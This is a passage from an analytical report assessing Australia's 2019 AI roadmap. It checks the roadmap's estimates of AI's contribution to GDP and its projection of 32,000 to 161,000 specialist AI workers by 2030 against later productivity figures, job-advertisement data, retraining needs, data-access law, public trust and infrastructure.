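| Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia, 2023 | $45–115 billion | Generative AI, Australia | Annual, by 2030 | Microsoft and the Tech Council |
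| PwC, 2025 | Up to 15 percentage points of GDP | AI, world | Cumulative growth to 2035 | PwC |
| Productivity Commission, 2025 | $116 billion | AI, Australia | Annual, after ten years | Australian Government |
| EY, 2026 | $95–116 billion | AI, Australia | Annual, by 2036 | EY |

Three of the Australian studies give figures of $115 billion or $116 billion, but these figures do not confirm one another. Microsoft and the Tech Council's figure comes from the fastest of three scenarios and covers only generative AI. The Commission's is 4.3% of an economy of $2.67 trillion, while EY's is 3.2% of a future economy of about $3.6 trillion, so EY expects a smaller effect relative to the size of the economy. EY also aligned its assumptions with the Commission's findings, so its result is not an independent check.

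This evidence suggests that AI could plausibly make Australia's annual GDP 2–5% higher by the mid-2030s. Acemoglu's method would put the gain nearer 1%, and rapid progress in AI could push it well above 5%. None of these studies supports using $315 billion as the value of AI.

### What productivity and adoption data can show

Australian productivity growth was weak when the roadmap came out, and it has stayed weak. According to EY, labour productivity grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the ten years to 2026, less than a quarter of the rate in the decade before.

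The Commission's central estimate of a 4.3% gain works out at about 0.4 percentage points a year. Adding that to the recent average would give growth of about 0.7% a year, which is more than double the current rate but still below the earlier decade's rate of over 1.2%.

The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023 and that another 23% planned to within a year. The estimate comes from CSIRO rather than the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and it is now more than three years old. It counts adopters without measuring how much they use AI, so it gives little indication of economic value.

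AI may be raising productivity even when the official figures are weak. National statistics measure total output and hours worked, so they cannot separate AI's contribution from the effects of investment, commodity prices or population change. They also tend to miss free products and improvements in quality. The Commission cites research finding that US growth between 2005 and 2015 would have been 0.11 percentage points a year higher if official figures had properly counted free digital content. Firms may also spend heavily on training and reorganisation before they see any return, which delays the measured gain.

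For the same reasons, a future rise in productivity would not prove the optimistic estimates right. McKinsey's target year of 2025 has passed, and researchers cannot tell from GDP figures whether automation added the $30–60 billion that the roadmap cited. AlphaBeta's scenario is easier to check because in 2028 researchers could recalculate digital innovation's share of GDP in Australia and other advanced economies and see whether the gap has closed.

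## The 161,000 workers and the other conditions for adopting AI

AI can raise productivity only if some people can build and maintain the systems and many others can use them. Hajkowicz and colleagues list seven foundations for adopting AI: specialist workers, career transitions, data, trust, research, digital infrastructure and standards. They estimate a number only for specialist workers, and expect Australian industry to need between 32,000 and 161,000 of them by 2030.

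The roadmap's quick facts give only the top of that range, "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers", and an article for CSIRO by Donnellan (2019) also leaves out the lower figure. The word "new" is a smaller error, because the range in the main text is for the whole workforce. That workforce already had 6,600 people, so Australia would need to add between 25,400 and 154,400.

### How the team reached its range

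The team analysed more than 4 million Australian job advertisements published since 2014 and classed 5,200 of them as closely related to AI. They compared these with other, unnamed datasets and concluded that the number of AI specialists had grown from 650 in 2014 to 6,600 in 2019.

Job advertisements show openings rather than workers, so estimating the number of workers from them requires assumptions about how often employers hire without advertising and how long people stay in a job. The roadmap does not give these assumptions. The 2014 figure is also so small that new job titles could explain part of the growth. For example, a bank that started calling its statisticians machine learning engineers would have added to the count without hiring anyone.

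The growth rate from 2014 to 2019 was:

(6,600 ÷ 650)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ **59% a year**

Growth of 15% a year from 2019 would produce 32,000 AI specialists by 2030, and growth of 34% a year would produce 161,000. The workforce would double about every five years at 15% and every two and a half years at 34%. If growth had continued at 59%, Australia would have about 1.1 million AI specialists in 2030, far more than the 663,100 people in its information and communications technology (ICT) workforce in 2018. The team evidently expected growth to slow sharply, which was sensible, but they don't explain how they chose the two slower rates.

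They do not appear to have published a technical paper with the calculation, and without it nobody outside the team can check or update the range. The closest related work is *Differentiating artificial intelligence capability clusters in Australia* (Bratanova, Pham and colleagues, 2022), a CSIRO study whose authors include Hajkowicz. It also uses job advertisements, but to map where AI activity is concentrated, not to project how many workers the country will need.

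The roadmap also expected AI jobs to spread across the country, because the share in Sydney and Melbourne had fallen from 89% in 2015 to 75% in 2018. Later data do not show this spread. The National AI Centre found that the inner areas of Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth had 64% of AI job advertisements in 2024, and their shares had barely changed since 2015.

### Was there already a shortage?

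Hajkowicz and colleagues write that supply "is failing to meet demand". Their main example is that Australia had an estimated 301,000 data scientists in 2017, a number expected to grow by 2.4% a year, compared with 1.5% for all jobs. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because employment can grow quickly without one if enough people train for the work. The group is also about 46 times as large as the roadmap's count of AI specialists and almost half the size of the ICT workforce, so it must include many people who do fairly ordinary data work.

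The roadmap's graduate figures are a better argument. Australia produced only about 5,000 domestic ICT graduates a year, while forecasters expected the ICT workforce to grow by 20,000 a year. Migrants and people retraining from other jobs would have to fill most of the gap. The roadmap also calls for better mathematics teaching in the early years of school. This may be worthwhile, but it would come too late to help meet the projection, since a child who was five in 2019 will be 16 in 2030.

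Retraining looked more promising. The team estimated that about 500,000 ICT workers already had the foundations to specialise in AI, including 470,000 in occupations such as programming, networking and web development. About 5% of them would have to retrain to reach the bottom of the range, and 31% to reach the top. Retraining 5% is plausible, but retraining 31% would take a very large effort, and the roadmap does not estimate what it would cost.

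Experts in 2019 questioned Australia's capability and ambition, but not the projection's method. Information Age quoted Mary-Anne Williams, an AI professor at the University of Technology Sydney, who saw "little independent evidence" that Australia did unusually well in AI. It also cited a Deloitte survey in which 22% of Australian companies wanted to use AI to move ahead of competitors or widen a lead, compared with 55% in China. Half of the Australian companies only hoped to catch up. Companies that are catching up can often buy finished products, so they may need fewer specialists than the upper figure implies.

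The Australian Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2024) found that the extra pay advertised for AI jobs, compared with other jobs in the same occupation and state, fell from 11% in 2017 to 4% in 2023 and 2024. If a shortage of AI skills had been getting worse, this premium should have risen.

More recent figures are much higher, although they come from a different method. PwC's *Two futures for Australian jobs in an AI era* (2026) puts the premium for AI skills in 2025 at 59% in technology, media and telecommunications, but only 12% in health and 8% in energy, utilities and resources. This is a problem for the roadmap, because employers in two of its proposed areas of specialisation offer the smallest premiums for the workers they would need.

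### The Tech Council's 200,000 jobs

The Tech Council of Australia's *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024) counts more than 33,000 AI workers in 2023 and forecasts up to 200,000 by 2030. The forecast adds 39,000 other jobs to the roadmap's upper figure of 161,000, so it is not independent support for that figure.

| Year | Tech workers in AI | Source of that figure | Other workers in AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
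| 2014 | 650 | Roadmap | 160 | 810 |
| 2019 | 6,600 | Roadmap | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| 2023 | 27,000 | Tech Council | 6,600 | 33,600 |
| 2030 | 161,000 | Roadmap, top of range | 39,000 | 200,000 |

For every 100 tech workers, the Tech Council added about 24 others in areas such as sales, human resources, law and management, using a ratio from its earlier research on the technology industry. The definition is generous, since the report's list of occupations that could supply operations staff for AI companies includes aquaculture farmers and funeral workers. According to InnovationAus, the Tech Council expects 200,000 jobs only if the federal government provides deliberate policy support.

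Only the 2023 figure is new. The Tech Council produced it by extending the roadmap's numbers using the share of Australian LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in an AI occupation. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Workday sponsored the Tech Council's report. People can add a skill to their profile without changing jobs, and they had good reason to do so after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The count of 27,000 specialists in 2023 looks too high. Australia would have had only about 21,000 by then on the roadmap's fastest growth path, 34% a year. Job advertisements from the same period do not show a boom on this scale either.

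### What employers have advertised for since

Two studies of job advertisements show demand rising until about 2021 and then levelling off or falling:

- **Lightcast data.** The National AI Centre counted 2,027 advertisements seeking AI skills in 2015 and 10,634 in 2024. Their share of all advertisements rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but the numbers had been drifting down since 2022, along with job vacancies generally.
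- **SEEK data.** The Treasury used advertisements from Australia's largest job site, which covered about twice as many openings as Lightcast. It counted an advertisement only if it named one specific AI skill, such as the programming library PyTorch, or at least two general ones. On this stricter test, AI jobs rose from 0.06% of advertisements in 2017 to 0.2% in 2021, then slipped to 0.17% in early 2024.

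The results depend heavily on the choice of keywords and database. Both studies found that AI jobs were a very small part of the market, and on the Treasury's figures one advertisement in 588 was for an AI job.

PwC reports that Australian advertisements requiring AI skills then doubled between 2024 and 2025, after four years of limited growth. Hiring of specialists with advanced skills such as machine learning grew by more than 80%. The specialist figure is the most relevant recent one for the roadmap's projection, because PwC separates specialists from people who only use AI tools.

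Demand for AI workers, broadly defined, kept growing in 2026. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that advertisements mentioning AI skills were 72.6% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, while all advertisements fell by 6.4%. According to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*, mentions of Anthropic's Claude rose by 274% in one quarter and mentions of prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for AI, rose by 150%. Many of the jobs that mention AI skills would not count as specialist work in the roadmap's sense, such as an accounting job that involves using Claude.

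The roadmap's two growth paths would put the specialist workforce at about 18,000 or 50,000 in 2026. None of these sources includes a count of the people doing the work, so we can't tell from them which path is closer to the real number. Given the surge since 2024, 32,000 by 2030 looks achievable. The workforce will probably reach 161,000 only if it includes the many developers who adapt existing models to a company's needs, work that hardly existed when the team set its definition.

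### Does AI that writes code reduce the need for specialists?

AI coding tools could raise or lower demand for workers. If a programmer can do twice as much, a company may need fewer programmers for the same project. But software also becomes cheaper, so companies may commission more of it and need specialists to connect AI models to their own data and check the results.

So far, demand for AI skills has risen while the wider technology job market has shrunk. Tech vacancies fell by about 5,000, or 15%, in a year, according to Information Age's *Tech job vacancies plunge 15pc in a year* (2026). Only six tech occupations still had a shortage of workers, according to Information Age's *Only six tech jobs now face worker shortages in Australia* (2026). Vacancies across the whole economy were also 31.2% below their 2022 peak, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no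 AI impact on job vacancies* (2026), so AI may not be the main cause of the fall in tech vacancies.

Official data suggest that AI has had a small, mostly negative effect on job vacancies. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), 82% of businesses reported that AI had made no difference to their vacancies, 4% said it had reduced them, and less than 1% said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction. Xinhua reports that 8% of all businesses expected AI to reduce vacancies over the next year, while 1% expected it to increase them. These figures are shares of businesses, so they do not show how many jobs are involved.

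In *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that occupations more exposed to automation by generative AI had grown more slowly than others. It called the results suggestive rather than definitive. PwC places software developers, systems administrators and web technicians among the jobs in which AI takes over the more expert tasks. Worldwide, advertisements for such jobs have grown half as fast as advertisements for jobs in which AI takes over the routine work.

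Many of the 500,000 workers in the roadmap's pool are in the occupations that PwC thinks AI will make less skilled, which gives them a stronger reason to retrain than they had in 2019. It may also mean that fewer of them will be needed in total, even if the number of AI specialists keeps rising.

### Career transitions

Most workers will never become AI specialists, and the roadmap's second foundation is about helping them adapt. It calls for governments, companies and workers to start retraining early, so people can leave declining occupations before they lose their jobs. It recommends training in both digital and social skills and suggests micro-credentials, which are short courses on a single skill. It doesn't specify who should pay or how many people need help.

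The case for urgency relied on forecasts. The World Economic Forum forecast that AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide and create 133 million by 2022. AlphaBeta and Google estimated that Australians would need to spend 33% more time learning new skills over their lifetimes.

The upheaval has not yet happened in Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that workers were not changing occupations any faster than before and that young people's job outcomes had mostly held up. Work within jobs is changing more quickly. PwC found that the Australian occupations most exposed to AI had added an average of 187 new skills in six years, compared with 93 in the least exposed. Training people in their current jobs may therefore be more useful, for now, than preparing them for new ones.

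### Data

Machine learning systems need large sets of examples, and the most useful examples are often private. The roadmap illustrates this with a project to detect acute kidney injury, which DeepMind, Google's AI company, carried out with the Royal Free Hospital in London. The project involved the records of 1.6 million patients. Hajkowicz and colleagues write that protecting those records was harder than designing the algorithms, and that the British privacy regulator "identified some concerns". That description is too mild, because in 2017 the regulator ruled that the hospital trust had broken data protection law, partly by not properly telling patients how it would use their records.

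The roadmap calls for more open, well-labelled data and clearer guidance on the use of private information. It also warns of "data creep", in which organisations gradually combine datasets until they know far more about a person than any single dataset reveals. Improving data and protecting privacy can conflict, since a more detailed dataset is usually better for training AI but worse for privacy.

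The main measure on data access since the roadmap is the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which lets federal agencies share data with accredited government bodies and Australian universities. Private companies cannot be accredited, so the Act does little for the start-ups that the roadmap hoped to encourage. As passed, the Act expires in 2027.

### Trust and standards

Hajkowicz and colleagues write that people may hesitate to use AI because they hand over some control to a machine, may expose private information, and usually can't see how the system reaches its results. The roadmap's evidence is mostly about driverless cars. In an American survey taken shortly after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in March 2018, 64% of millennials said they would not ride in one, up from 49%.

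Trust in self-driving cars is a poor guide to trust in other kinds of AI, because a mistake in a car can kill the user. The National AI Centre cites a KPMG survey in which two in three people said they regularly used AI tools in 2024, even though these tools are as hard to inspect as the AI in cars. People seem willing to use AI they don't understand when a mistake would do little harm. A lack of trust is more likely to limit adoption in medicine and transport, which are both in the roadmap's areas of specialisation.

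The government first responded with eight voluntary ethics principles, which it released shortly before the roadmap, according to Inspiring NSW's *AI roadmap released* (2019). The most important later step was the AI Safety Institute, and the government has yet to decide on the proposed safety regulator. The roadmap recommends common standards on matters such as safety, explainability and data formats, and leaves the details to bodies such as Standards Australia.

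### Research, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity

The roadmap calls for more research and development, noting that Australia spent 1.9% of GDP on it, compared with an OECD average of 2.4%. Bratanova and colleagues report that the 2021 AI Action Plan included $124 million for AI.

On infrastructure, the roadmap mainly covers internet access in remote areas, where a farm robot may have no connection. It cites two existing federal programs, one for mobile black spots and one for regional connectivity. It mentions high-performance computing only briefly. Its cybersecurity advice is general, stating that Australia needs better defences because AI creates new weaknesses and gives criminals new tools.

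Computing has since become the larger issue, because generative AI runs in data centres that need a lot of electricity. According to PwC, the types of equipment and buildings associated with data centres accounted for 75% of the increase in private investment growth in the September 2025 quarter. The government's main response, its planned rules for large data centres, is not yet law.
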